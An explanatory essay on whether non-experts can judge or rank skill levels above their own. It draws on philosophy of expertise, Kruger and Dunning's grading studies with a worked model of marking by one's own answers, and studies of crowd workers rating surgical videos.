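# Why non-experts cannot tell adjacent skill levels apart, and what this means for judging AI

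## What it means to judge a skill one does not have

People often have to judge skills they do not have. Patients choose surgeons and managers hire programmers, mostly based on whatever they know about surgery or code. Someone who learned the rules of chess last week has the same problem when watching two strong players. Neither player leaves a piece where the other can take it for nothing. One of them moves a rook one square sideways, and the spectator can't tell whether the move was part of a deep plan or a wasted turn. After an hour, the spectator is sure that both players know what they are doing but can't say which of them is better. When one player resigns, the spectator learns who won but still doesn't know why.

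A *skill level* is how well someone or something performs in a field, measured where possible by results rather than reputation. Two levels are *adjacent* when the weaker performer sometimes does better, but the stronger does better over many tries. If one chess player wins 60 per cent of games against another, with no draws, the weaker player still wins four games in ten, so a single game is poor evidence of who is better. Over 100 independent games, the stronger player finishes ahead about 97 per cent of the time.

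The spectator was *judging by observation*, which means rating a performance by watching, hearing or reading it, without learning how it turned out. The resignation was an *outcome check*, a result that shows who did better without anyone having to judge quality. Whether a program runs correctly is another outcome check. A *visible gap* is a difference in skill that a given observer can detect from the performance, and a *decisive gap* is one large enough that the stronger side nearly always gets the better result. A grandmaster may notice within ten moves a gap that a beginner never notices, but the weaker player loses either way. Observers can also notice differences that don't affect the result. Even a *lay judge* (someone who judges without training in the field) can tell a player who bangs the pieces down confidently from a hesitant one, but banging the pieces down doesn't help a player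 win.

### Distance, rank and imposture

"Non-experts can't judge experts" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. It might mean that observers cannot tell how far above them a performer is (the distance claim), that they cannot rank two performers who are both above them (the ranking claim), or that they cannot tell an expert from someone who is faking it (the impostor claim).

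A beginner loses every game to the world champion, and probably every game to a good club player too. The beginner's results therefore show that both opponents are better, but not by how much. This is the distance claim, and it holds here even though the beginner has many outcome checks. It is still easy to rank the two opponents by having them play each other.

The ranking claim can also hold where the impostor claim fails. If a car starts after either of two good mechanics has worked on it, but not after a fraud has, the owner can identify the fraud without knowing anything about engines and still be unable to say which mechanic did the better job. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* similarly separates identifying a genuine expert among posers from assessing how expert that person is. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001), which set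 the terms of the modern debate, traces the worry about posers to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone could distinguish a real doctor from a man pretending to be one.

### How far up people can see

A well-known informal statement of the problem comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Level Above Mine*, offers it as a general rule he has observed that "you can't discriminate between levels too far above your own". His illustration is a person who earnestly told him that he was really bright and ought to go to college. The compliment was sincere, and it topped out at the highest category the speaker had to hand. Yudkowsky suggests that anything more than about one standard deviation above the observer may start to blur, and immediately calls this "a cool-sounding wild guess". (On a bell curve, someone one standard deviation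 above the average outdoes about 84 per cent of people.)

This claim is about distant levels. It doesn't show that people can't recognize the next level up, and if the wild guess were right, a level half a standard deviation up should be fairly easy to recognize. His follow-up essay, *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008), drops the qualification and claims that the grades above one's own are hard to distinguish. Its evidence is also anecdotal, this time from AI conferences.

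Some of the anecdotes, however, suggest that people can rank others who are more able than they are. A friend of Yudkowsky's read a probability textbook by the physicist E. T. Jaynes and compared Jaynes to a thousand-year-old vampire, on the fantasy convention that vampires grow stronger with age. When Yudkowsky asked whether he gave the same impression, the friend awkwardly said no. Another acquaintance, asked to name someone with substantially more native intelligence than Yudkowsky, named the mathematician John Conway. If the friend and the acquaintance were less able than both of the people they were comparing (Yudkowsky doesn't say), they ranked their superiors without much trouble. But nobody had an outcome to check the rankings against, so they may have been wrong. The friend was also judging Jaynes by a book, which shows only an author's best side.

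There is better evidence that people judge performances less accurately the further those performances are from their own level, and part of it comes from experts judging novices. In *Adaptation and fallibility in experts’ judgments of novice performers*, a study of competition judges, expertise made judges more accurate about high-level competitions and less accurate about low-level ones. The proposed explanation is adaptation level theory, which holds that people discriminate best near the standard they are used to and worse the further a performance lies from it. Experts are used to performances close to the ideal, so they have trouble telling weak competitors apart. The result for high-level competitions fits the idea that people also have trouble judging skill above their own level, since judges with less expertise were less accurate there. But lower accuracy doesn't mean they could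 see no differences at all. Finding out what an observer at a given level misses requires finer measurements, such as David Dunning's experiments with students who estimate other students' test scores.

### Judging down, and judging by social signs

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologist Harry Collins and his colleague Robert Evans tried to list all the ways people judge expertise. Their list is part of what they call the Periodic Table of Expertises, which also covers the kinds of expertise that people judge. The basic division is between judgments that rely on understanding the subject and those that rely on understanding the experts.

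*Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, a reader's summary of the table, calls judging with an understanding of the subject "down-directional". The plainest form is *downward discrimination*, in which the judge knows more about the field than the person being judged, as a chess teacher does with a pupil. The summary's example is peer review, but reviewers may know only as much as the author, so "downward" has to include judging equals. Referred expertise is skill from one field used in another, as when a physicist runs a telescope project.

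Technical connoisseurship complicates any simple picture of levels, because a person can understand a skill much better than they can perform it. An architect who has never laid a tile can still recommend tiles, from long experience of how people in the trade judge such things. Many sports coaches are in the same position. A performer is therefore "above" an observer, in the sense that matters here, when the performer's skill goes beyond what the observer understands. The observer's own ability to perform is only a rough guide to where that happens.

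People can use their understanding of experts to judge those at any skill level, including levels above their own. Everyone who grows up in a society learns something about when to distrust a politician or a salesman, which Collins and Evans call ubiquitous discrimination. Local discrimination comes from knowing the particular people involved. For example, a hospital porter may know which surgeon the other surgeons choose for their own families. Thomas and Buckmaster (2013) write in *Expertise and public policy*, a guide for the Australian parliament, that this kind of judging helps people decide who to believe when they cannot judge what to believe.

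On this account, reading about a subject does little to close the gap. *Transmuted Expertise* (2011), from the same research programme, argues that technical judgement rests on tacit knowledge, which people are only known to acquire through sustained contact with those who have it. Outsiders therefore rely on signs, which the summary of the table lists as credentials, track record and experience. Credentials leave out skilled people who never got the certificate, track records leave out newcomers, and experience, the best of the three, still doesn't guarantee skill. A licence is also little help in telling adjacent levels apart, because it shows only that its holder once met a standard, and two surgeons with the same licence may differ noticeably in skill.

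### Choosing between two experts

Goldman asks what a novice can reasonably do when two experts contradict each other. He assumes the novice has no opinions on the subject worth relying on and no time to become an expert. He identifies five sources of evidence the novice can use: the two experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

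A novice mostly can't evaluate the experts' arguments, having no way to check the premises. The novice can notice that one expert answers every point while the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman gives this some weight. Speed and smoothness count for less, because a well-coached witness has both. The number of experts on each side is misleading when the extra experts are repeating a leader. Bias is easier to detect. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors.

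Goldman puts most weight on track records. Novices can score past answers even in a field they don't understand, because some answers become easy to check later. Today only an astronomer can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. Likewise, anyone can confirm a mechanic's diagnosis once the car starts. Someone who is repeatedly right in advance, on questions with thousands of possible answers, is very unlikely to be guessing.

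Track records expose impostors fairly well. A novice can use them to rank two real experts only if the records differ on comparable questions and the novice can see them. Goldman concedes that a juror listening to two expert witnesses usually can't. Chess players are unusually easy to compare this way because an Elo rating summarizes a player's results against rated opponents in a single number.

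Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that the other criteria are weaker than they look. Agreement among experts counts as extra evidence only to the extent that they reached it independently, and he argues that a novice can't judge that extent. Scientists have to rely on one another, but how much they should do so varies by field, and knowing the right amount takes expertise in the field. In a debate, he expects a well-prepared debater to come across better than an expert every time, unless the expert also debates well. He thinks people who use Goldman's criteria are really extending the trust they already have to new sources, which works for people who started out trusting the right ones. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, concludes that outsiders should suspend judgement when specialists in a field disagree about the facts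 because the evidence is still coming in.

How serious this problem is depends on the field. Nguyen calls a field "obvious" if it produces results whose success an ordinary adult can see, and "subtle" if it doesn't. Axe-throwing is about as obvious as a field can be, because anyone can see whether the axe hits the target. Aeronautical engineering is indirectly obvious. Almost nobody can follow an engineer's calculations, but planes rarely crash, so outsiders have grounds to trust the discipline and therefore its licences and rankings. Number theory and abstract expressionism are probably subtle. A subtle field can gain credibility from an obvious one that relies on it, as particle physics does from nuclear engineering, whose successes outsiders can see. Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" if it has no such test of its own and can't gain credibility from another field. He thinks morality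 and aesthetics are likely examples.

An outsider can trust aircraft engineers as a profession because planes stay up, but this check is too coarse to show which of two competent engineers is better. For that, the outsider has to rely on the profession's own judgment.

### When judging is easier than doing

The main objection to this is that recognising good work is often much easier than producing it. A sudoku that took an hour to solve takes a minute to check. A diner who can't cook can tell which of two soups tastes better. If most fields work this way, non-experts should be able to judge skills they don't have.

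Levy partly concedes the point in a footnote, saying that judging between rival answers arguably takes less expertise than working out an answer from scratch, in part because the judge can build on whatever the rivals agree about. Nguyen's examples of people recognising someone better than themselves suggest how this might work. In one, an academic adviser keeps producing arguments that the student would never have found but, on reflection, accepts as better than his own. In another, a friend points out details in a painting that the viewer had missed but, once shown, finds important. In both cases, the less expert person couldn't have made the contribution but can see its worth afterwards. This seems to be the best reason to expect that people can often recognise skill just above their own, at least when the more skilled person explains things to them.

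But checking work can be easier than doing it and still be too hard for a layperson. Checking a proof in number theory is generally easier than finding one, yet Nguyen still can't tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage. The student with the adviser was already a partial expert. For the objection to succeed in a field, a layperson has to be able to carry out the check, and it has to be practical enough that someone will actually do it. The check also has to cover what matters. A diner is the final authority on whether the soup tastes good but can't judge whether the kitchen stored the chicken safely.

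To separate adjacent skill levels, a check must also give the two performers different results. Checking a finished sudoku exposes anyone who filled in the squares at random. But a good solver and a brilliant one both produce correct solutions, so the check can't distinguish them unless someone times them or gives them harder puzzles. The objection is therefore strong against the impostor claim in any field with a test that is easy to run, but strong against the ranking claim only where the test is hard enough that one of the two performers fails, or where it scores more finely than pass or fail.

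### Passing and being good

A machine's work *passes for human* when people mistake it for a person's. Whether it passes depends partly on who is judging, and passing doesn't show that the work is as good as an expert's. Collins and Evans's table allows a similar distinction between people. Its summary lists interactional expertise, whose holder may understand a field but cannot do its work, separately from contributory expertise, the ability to add something to the field. A sociologist who spends years among physicists and learns to talk about physics much as they do might well pass for a physicist in conversation, but fluent talk is poor evidence that the sociologist could find the error in a new calculation.

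A machine can also pass for human without being skilled, or fail to pass because it is too skilled. A terrible chess program easily passes for human, while a calculator that instantly multiplies two eight-digit numbers is recognizable as a machine because no person can do that.

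## Students who estimate other students' test scores

Multiple-choice tests are useful for measuring what an observer misses, because the experimenter can score each test exactly with an answer key, while the judge sees only the answers. The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning used this arrangement in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), the source of the Dunning–Kruger effect. Their explanation of why poor performers don't realize how poor they are applies just as much to judging others, though the effect is best known as a claim about self-assessment. Recognizing a grammatical sentence takes much the same knowledge as writing one, so people who lack that knowledge will misjudge other people's sentences as well as their own.

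### Grading classmates' grammar

In the third of their four studies, 84 Cornell undergraduates took a 20-question grammar test. Each question showed a sentence with one part underlined, and the student either accepted the underlined part or picked one of four rewordings. Someone guessing at random would get about 4 right. The students averaged 13.3 overall, with the bottom quarter (17 students) averaging 9.2 and the top quarter (19 students) averaging 16.4.

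Four to six weeks later, all the students in the top and bottom quarters came back to the laboratory. Each received five tests that classmates had completed and estimated how many answers on each test were right. The scores on the five tests had the same average and spread as the scores of the whole class, and the returning students knew this.

The weakest quarter of students graded less accurately than the strongest quarter. Kruger and Dunning calculated the correlation between each grader's estimates and the true scores, where 1 means that the two rose in perfect step and 0 means that they were unrelated. The average correlation was 0.37 for the bottom quarter and 0.66 for the top quarter. Over the five tests, the bottom quarter's estimates were off by a total of 17.4 questions, or about 3.5 per test, compared with 9.2, or about 1.8 per test, for the top quarter.

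The weak students' correlation of 0.37 suggests that they could see some of the difference between good and bad tests, though less than the strong students could. The study was small, and the gap between the two correlations was barely statistically significant. For some time there was little other evidence to compare it with. When Ehrlinger et al. (2008) reviewed the evidence that poor performers are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, they listed six studies of people judging their own answers and two of people judging someone else's, including this one.

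After the grading, the students looked at their own tests again and re-rated themselves. The bottom quarter had thought they had beaten 61 per cent of their classmates, when they had beaten about 10 per cent. The five tests they read were, on average, four questions better than their own, yet they raised their estimate to 65 per cent, a change small enough to be chance. The top quarter raised theirs from 70 per cent to 80, against a true figure of 89, but hardly changed their estimates of how many questions they had got right. Kruger and Dunning conclude that the strong students had misjudged their classmates because they found the questions fairly easy and assumed that everyone else did too. Reading five tests corrected that assumption, but only because the strong students could see the mistakes.

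*The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) describes a similar result with medical students who watched videotapes of other students conducting interviews. The best interviewers raised their self-ratings, bringing them closer to their supervisors' ratings, while the worst interviewers didn't change theirs.

The fourth study in the 1999 paper is the best evidence against the possibility that the weak graders simply took less care, because it changed only what people knew. Kruger and Dunning gave 140 students ten logic problems. Each problem described four cards and a rule, such as that any card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other, and students had to work out which cards to turn over to test the rule. A randomly chosen half of the students then spent about ten minutes on a packet that taught the technique, while the rest did something unrelated. Afterwards, everyone marked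 each of their original answers right or wrong.

Among students in the bottom quarter, those who had read the packet correctly judged whether 9.3 of their ten answers were right or wrong, compared with 3.5 for those who hadn't read it. Before reading it, the trained group believed they had solved 5.3 problems. Afterwards they estimated 1.0, much closer to the bottom quarter's actual average of 0.3. These students were grading their own work, so the study doesn't directly show that training helps people grade others. But judging whether an answer is right is the same task whoever wrote it, and ten minutes of instruction made these students much better at it.

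### A perfect score that looks average

Kruger and Dunning mainly compared weak judges with strong ones. They reported grading accuracy over all five tests together, so their results don't show whether the weak students underrated the best tests, overrated the worst, or both. Dunning later ran an experiment that tested this directly. The figures come from SmartPlanet's *Q&A*, an interview with him on a business news site, not a research paper.

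People took a logic test, then looked at tests that other students had completed, ranging from terrible to perfect, and estimated how many of the 20 answers were right on each. Everyone could tell when a student had only about 4 right. But they estimated that the student with a perfect 20 had 12 or 13 right, which Dunning describes as looking merely average. Offering up to $50 for correct estimates made no difference.

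The interview omits how many people took part, how many tests each person judged, the judges' own scores, and how much their estimates varied. This makes it hard to say how precise the "12 or 13" is, so the experiment deserves less weight than the 1999 studies. *On Identifying Human Capital* (Dunning, 2015), a review of this research, reaches the same general conclusion, that most people fail to recognize genius in others because their own expertise is flawed.

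If the result is right, it supports the distance claim quite strongly, because the judges underestimated the perfect scorer's 20 correct answers by seven or eight. It also counts against the impostor claim, at least for impostors who know almost nothing, because everyone could spot the worst performer. The evidence on ranking is more mixed. The judges still put the perfect scorer far above the person with 4 right. According to Dunning, though, they agreed about who the poor performers were but not about who the top performers were, as one would expect if people have trouble ranking others who are all better than they are.

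The judges saw only the answers, whereas the student in Nguyen's example has an adviser who explains why an answer is right. A perfect scorer might have seemed much better than average if given five minutes to talk the judges through the hard questions.

### Marking by one's own answers

Dunning's explanation is that people compare each answer with their own. When a correct answer differs from theirs, they assume the other person got it wrong.

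In this example with invented numbers, a judge got 13 questions right on a 20-question test with four options per question. The judge then marks other people's tests, counting every answer that matches their own as correct. Assume that people's errors are independent, so one person getting a question wrong makes nobody else more likely to get it wrong, and that the three wrong options are equally tempting.

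The judge gives a perfect test 13 out of 20, because its answers match the judge's only on the 13 questions the judge got right. On a test with 4 right answers, the judge agrees with 65 per cent of those 4, which gives 2.6 points. On the 16 wrong answers, the judge is also wrong 35 per cent of the time and has picked the same wrong option in a third of those cases, which adds about 1.9 points. The total of about 4.5 is only half a point too high, while the perfect test's score is seven points too low.

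More generally, if *a* is the share of questions the judge got right, each extra correct answer on someone's test raises the mark by *a* − (1 − *a*)/3 points on average. The first term is the chance that the judge recognizes a correct answer, and the second is the chance that a wrong answer would have matched one of the judge's own mistakes. For this judge, the increase is 0.65 − 0.12, or about half a point, so real differences look about half as big as they are. For a judge who guesses, *a* is 0.25 and the two terms cancel, so everyone gets the same mark on average, regardless of skill.

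| Judge's own score | Average mark for a test with 4 right | Average mark for a test with 12 right | Mark for a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (guessing) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 9 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 9 |
| 13 | 4.5 | 8.7 | 13 |
| 17 | 4.2 | 10.6 | 17 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 20 |

All the judges in the table give the worst test about the same mark, because 4 right is close to what guessing produces, and a test at the guessing level matches anyone's answers about a quarter of the time. Their marks for the perfect test range from 5 to 20. The model therefore reproduces what Dunning reports, that judges agree about poor performers and disagree about top ones. In the model, the judge with 13 right also underrates a test with 12 right by more than three points, despite having done slightly better. So knowing more than someone makes it possible to judge them (Collins and Evans's downward discrimination)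 but doesn't ensure that the judgment is accurate.

The model also applies to adjacent skill levels. Suppose the judge with 13 right compares the perfect test with one that has 18 right. The judge gives the better test the higher mark about 73 per cent of the time, ties them 21 per cent of the time and reverses the order 6 per cent of the time, because the weaker test's mistakes match the judge's own. A judge with 9 right gets the order right only 54 per cent of the time and reverses it 16 per cent of the time. Both would do better with more questions. On a test this short, a judge who knows somewhat less than two strong performers can still usually rank them, but a judge who knows much less often can't.

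Real people probably don't mark strictly by their own answers. The grammar study lets us check, because it had five options per question and reports the graders' own scores. A top-quarter student who marked this way would underrate the average test by about 2 questions, for a total error of at least 10 or 11 over five tests. The actual figure was fairly close, at 9.2. But a bottom-quarter student would underrate the average test by more than 6 questions, for a total of at least 31, and the actual figure was 17.4. The weak students must have been doing something more forgiving. Perhaps they sometimes saw that a classmate's answer was better than their own. Errors also aren't independent. Most people get the easy questions right, so even a weak grader and a strong student agree more often than they would if errors were independent. The weak students may also have known that they were unsure,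 and relied partly on a guess about how a typical classmate does.

### Whether unsure judges just guess near the average

That last possibility is a rival explanation, and Spencer Greenberg and Belen Cobeta propose a version of it for self-assessment in *Study Report* (2024), which they call the "Closer-To-The-Average Effect". Someone who has never thrown a dart should start by assuming that they are about as good as other beginners. Three bad throws are weak evidence that they are worse, and a hundred are strong evidence. Until they have strong evidence, the sensible estimate lies between the average and their true skill. Bad players will therefore overrate themselves and good players will underrate themselves, though neither group is being irrational.

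The same reasoning applies to judging other people. A judge who can't tell whether many of the answers on a perfect test are right should estimate its score at below 20, because most people don't get 20. This underestimate doesn't require any special difficulty in recognizing superior work.

A judge who moves every estimate towards the average should overrate bad tests as well as underrate good ones. Suppose the average score is 13 and the judge goes halfway towards it. The perfect test then gets 16.5 and the test with 4 right gets 8.5, but Dunning's judges didn't overrate the bad test in this way. To give the perfect test a 13, such a judge would have to ignore the answers completely, and would then give the bad test 13 as well. Algebraically, marking by one's own answers also pulls estimates towards a fixed number, but that number is the guessing score of 5, not the average. It therefore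 barely changes the estimates for bad tests, which already score near 5, and lowers the estimates for good ones.

The rival explanation could still work with one of two added assumptions. The first is that judges are more certain about bad tests, because bad answers look obviously bad, and so have less reason to fall back on the average. That may well be true, but it assumes that judges become less certain as the performer gets better, which is most of what needed explaining. The second is that judges are harsh in general, guessing near the average and then taking four points off everybody. Only two scores are reported, so nothing rules this out, but it would be strange, because students in Dunning's other experiments tended to overestimate how well their classmates had done.

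So guessing near the average can't fully explain Dunning's result, although it may explain why the weak students in the grammar study made smaller errors than they would have by marking strictly by their own answers. The $50 doesn't help decide between the two explanations, because money can't give judges knowledge they lack, whether they guess near the average or mark by their own answers. Sorting the estimates by the judge's own score would be more useful. If people mark by their own answers, a judge who got 9 right should estimate the perfect test's score at about 9, and a judge who got 17 right should estimate it at about 17.

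### Is the Dunning–Kruger effect a statistical artefact?

Critics have argued for two decades about whether the Dunning-Kruger effect, which concerns how people judge their own ability, exists. The usual evidence is a graph. Researchers sort people into quarters by test score and plot each quarter's average score next to its average self-estimate. On average, people in the bottom quarter overestimate their scores by a lot, and people in the top quarter underestimate theirs somewhat.

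Random numbers produce much the same graph. An article on Social Science Space describes a team that generated random scores and self-ratings for 1,154 imaginary people. In data like these, the bottom quarter ranks around the 12th or 13th percentile on average and rates itself around the 50th, so it appears to overrate itself by about 37 points. Economics from the Top Down (2022) calls this autocorrelation, or correlating something with itself. The overestimate is the self-rating minus the score, so when it is compared with the score, the score is part of both quantities.

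This is a good reason to distrust the graph, which can appear even if the unskilled are no worse at judging themselves than everyone else. But random self-ratings describe people who have no idea how well they did, and if real people were like that, it would be an important fact about them. An article in Scientific American makes the same criticism of the graph using actual scores. On a 20-question logic test that Kruger and Dunning used, the bottom quarter got 10 right and the top quarter got 17. Both guessed about 14, so neither group was very far off in absolute terms.

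An older form of the objection is regression to the mean. Test scores reflect luck as well as skill, so the bottom quarter includes people who had a bad day, and their self-estimates will look too high even if they know their own ability perfectly. Dunning answers that researchers can estimate the effect of luck and correct for it. When he and his colleagues did this with a college exam, the overestimation at the bottom hardly shrank. Burson, Larrick and Klayman made a separate criticism in 2006, that people misjudge how hard a task is for everyone else. When a task feels hard, everybody rates themselves low compared with others, so the strong performers make the biggest mistakes. Dunning replies that poor performers also overestimate the number of questions they got right, which doesn't involve comparing themselves with anybody.

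Greenberg and Cobeta tested 1,817 Americans on a range of intelligence tasks and found the usual pattern. On average, the bottom quarter placed themselves at the 63rd percentile and the top quarter placed themselves at the 70th. They reproduced this pattern in a simulation in which everyone guesses too close to the average and rates themselves slightly too high. Nothing in the simulation makes the unskilled worse at judging themselves. Their conclusion is probably the fairest one, that Kruger and Dunning's explanation might still be true but this pattern alone doesn't favour it.

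Chess gives a cleaner test, because tournament players have a public rating that they know and that updates with their results. For *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (2025), Patrick Heck and colleagues surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, who averaged 18.8 years of tournament experience. The players put their ability 89 Elo points above their actual ratings, an advantage that would, by the study's estimate, let them outscore an equally rated opponent by nearly two to one. Low-rated players overestimated themselves the most, and top-rated players judged their ability about right. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments*, the researchers designed the study to address the statistical objections and preregistered their methods.

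Luck in the ratings could partly explain why low-rated players were furthest off. It can't easily explain an average overestimate of 89 points across the whole sample, since lucky and unlucky players should roughly cancel out. Ratings that lagged behind improving players probably don't explain most of it either, because only 11.3 per cent of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed a year later. This is good evidence that people overrate themselves even with constant feedback from their games. It is weaker evidence for Kruger and Dunning's explanation, because wishful thinking would also produce this overconfidence and may be more common among weaker players.

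All of this concerns judging oneself. Nobody asked the chess players to rate anyone else's play, and a player who overrates their own ability could still judge a stranger's accurately. The artefact argument does little to weaken the grading result in the 1999 study, because the researchers compared each student's marks with the true scores of other people's tests, so the grader's own score doesn't appear on both sides. If luck had put some able students in the bottom quarter, it would have made the two groups of graders look more alike, and the real gap in grading accuracy would be somewhat larger than the one Kruger and Dunning found.

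## Surgeons on video: when untrained raters agree with experts

Since the early 2010s, researchers have paid strangers on the internet with no medical training to score videos of surgical tasks, and the strangers' average scores have usually been close to those of expert surgeons. If judging a skill took much the same knowledge as having it, the strangers should have been very bad at this. Their results are the strongest evidence against the idea that non-experts can't judge experts, since every surgeon in the videos knows far more about surgery than the people scoring them.

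In *Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skills* (2015), Holst, Kowalewski and colleagues filmed 12 surgeons with varying experience of robotic surgery as each used a robot to close a live pig's bladder. Seven expert surgeons scored every video, as did 50 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay (75 cents a video in this study). None of the raters knew who was operating. Both groups used a scale called GEARS, which awards 1 to 5 points in each of five areas: depth perception, use of both hands, efficiency, control of force and control of the robot. The crowd's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.95. The crowd finished in under five hours, while the experts took 14 days.

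In *Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skill* (White, Kowalewski and colleagues, 2015), 49 surgeons were filmed doing two practice tasks with no patient or animal involved. Thirty crowd workers and three experts scored each video. Agreement between the crowd and the experts, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was 0.84 on one task and 0.92 on the other. Alpha tends to be higher than an ordinary correlation. If the two sets of scores were equally spread out, these figures would correspond to correlations of about 0.72 and 0.85.

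Some of these researchers founded C-SATS, a company that sells assessments of surgical videos, so their business depended on the answer. GeekWire names the founders as Derek Streat, Thomas Lendvay, Timothy Kowalewski, Lee White and Bryan Comstock. Three of them co-wrote the pig study, and four co-wrote the practice-task study, which has six authors. Johnson & Johnson bought the company in 2018 (Bouchegnies, 2018, *Johnson & Johnson acquires C-SATS, a UW CoMotion-supported spinout*). None of this suggests that anyone altered the scores, but it is a good reason to look for tests by people with no financial interest in the result.

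*Crowdsourced assessment of surgical skills* (2022), a systematic review by a Danish group, covers 32 studies. Most found moderate to very strong agreement between crowds and experts, but six found questionable agreement or none. On its website, C-SATS quotes a more favourable review from the same year, which found crowd ratings "uniformly" accurate.

### Visible movements and many raters

Untrained raters probably agree with experts partly because anyone can see much of what surgeons score. A layperson may not know which layer of tissue the surgeon should be cutting, but can see an instrument miss its target and go back. The scale also helps by breaking "is this a good surgeon?" into smaller questions. *Development and application of quality assurance methods for interventions*, part of a trial of oesophageal surgery, had surgeons use a scale on which a middling score for instrument handling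 means competent use that occasionally looked stiff or awkward, which most people can recognize. Dunning's judges had no such scale, and mistakes in answers to logic problems aren't visible in the same way.

*Crowd-Sourced Assessment of Technical Skills for Validation of Basic Laparoscopic Urologic Skills* (2016) gives some direct support for this. It compared crowd scores with teaching surgeons' scores and with measurements of how the instruments moved. The three agreed well enough to support two of the four basic tasks as tests of skill.

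The other part of the explanation is averaging. Suppose a single rater's scores correlate with true skill at only 0.4, and raters' errors are independent. If the variance of true skill is 1, the variance of each rater's errors is 5.25, and the average of *n* such raters correlates with true skill at 1/√(1 + 5.25/*n*). That comes to 0.81 for 10 raters, 0.92 for 30 and 0.95 for 50. Generous and harsh errors tend to cancel out, while the skill that all the raters partly see stays in the average. A crowd can therefore agree closely with experts even if hardly anyone in it is a good judge. Mass votes on chatbots depend on the same arithmetic.

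Averaging doesn't remove errors that the raters share. If everyone mistakes speed for skill, 5,000 raters will make the same mistake as 50. Averaging also doesn't correct differences that everyone underestimates. If each rater sees half the true gap between two surgeons, the average will show half the gap too, though it will still rank the better surgeon first.

### Surgeons of nearly equal skill

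A correlation of 0.95 among surgeons of varied experience is weak evidence that the crowd can rank two surgeons who are nearly equal. Suppose the true skill of a mixed group has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3 points, and the crowd's average score for each surgeon contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1.45 points. Squaring these gives variances of 9 and 2.1. Skill therefore accounts for 9 of the 11.1, or 81 per cent, of the variance in the scores, and the correlation between skill and score is the square root of that, 0.90.

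If we keep only surgeons from a band one third as wide, the standard deviation of their skill is 1 point and the noise is unchanged. Skill now accounts for 1 part in 3.1 of the variance, or 32 per cent, and the correlation falls to about 0.57. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. The raters are as good as before, but the differences between surgeons are now smaller than the raters' errors. If skill and noise both follow bell curves, the crowd ranks a random pair of surgeons correctly 86 per cent of the time in the mixed group and 69 per cent in the narrow one.

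Hiring more raters reduces only the noise that comes from their independent errors. If that were the only noise, nine times as many raters would bring the correlation back up to 0.90. But some noise also comes from the videos, because a surgeon may have been filmed on a bad day.

### Tests on practising surgeons

Leaving out the beginners is the best way to find out how much this matters. *Measuring to Improve* (Ghani, Miller and colleagues, 2016) did so with 12 practising surgeons in Michigan, using 76 clips of them removing prostates with a surgical robot. Twenty-five fellow surgeons gave 351 ratings in 15 days, and 680 crowd workers gave 2,990 in 38 hours. Lendvay and Comstock also co-wrote this study.

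The overall scores from the crowd and the surgeon raters correlated at 0.78. This is high, but lower than in the pig study, as expected from range restriction, although the operation was also different. Under the bell-curve assumption, the two groups would put a random pair in the same order nearly four times in five. They consistently agreed on the order of the lower-scoring surgeons, and their ratings correlated especially closely for the less skilled performances. So people with no medical training could rank some practising surgeons, all of them far more skilled than the crowd. This is a counterexample to the ranking claim, though a weaker one for the best surgeons in the group.

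The evidence supports the distance claim better. Surgeons gave their colleagues scores from 15.8 to 21.7, while the crowd's scores ran only from 19.2 to 20.9, less than a third of that range. Random noise could have widened the experts' range a little, but it probably isn't the main reason, because each score was based on about 29 expert ratings. The crowd's scores were furthest off at the bottom, even though the crowd and the experts agreed about the order there. The crowd gave the weakest surgeon at least 3 points more than the experts did, whereas its top score was only 0.8 below theirs. Dunning's judges did the reverse, spotting the worst test easily and underrating the best. The crowd's pattern looks more like unsure people giving everyone a fairly generous average, which is the kind of explanation Greenberg and Cobeta proposed for self-ratings.

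Crowds did much worse on a harder operation. *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy* (Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues, 2023) used videos of eight keyhole operations to remove the oesophagus, each about three and a half hours long and all performed by consultant surgeons. The researchers cut the videos into 64 clips, and two experts and about 31 crowd workers scored each clip on a scale from 4 to 20. Crowd and experts gave the same average score, 14.34, but agreed poorly about which clips deserved higher scores. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 for none, was 0.18, against the 0.7 that the researchers had set as acceptable. The experts' scores for single clips ranged from 7.5 to 19.5, and the crowd's from 12.8 to 15.6. In rankings of the eight operations, the two groups agreed only on which was worst.

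The experts' scores also correlated at 0.76 with a more detailed assessment of the full operations, while the crowd's scores correlated at only 0.19. But the same experts made the detailed assessments, so the higher correlation may only reflect their consistency. Blood loss is a better check because it isn't a matter of opinion. Patients lost less blood in the operations that the experts scored highly (a correlation of −0.81), and the link with the crowd's scores was weaker (−0.39). Both figures are very rough because they come from only eight operations, and the experts may have marked surgeons down for bleeding they could see in the videos.

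Three of the researchers behind the Danish review later ran their own test, in which the crowd did poorly. In *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, Olsen, Konge and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier studies made the task too easy by comparing experts with unrealistically bad novices. They chose five trainees who had never performed robotic surgery, five experienced robotic surgeons who had never done this operation and five who did it regularly. All 15 performed three parts of the operation on a simulator, and 149 unpaid volunteers from a Danish patients' group each rated ten five-minute videos.

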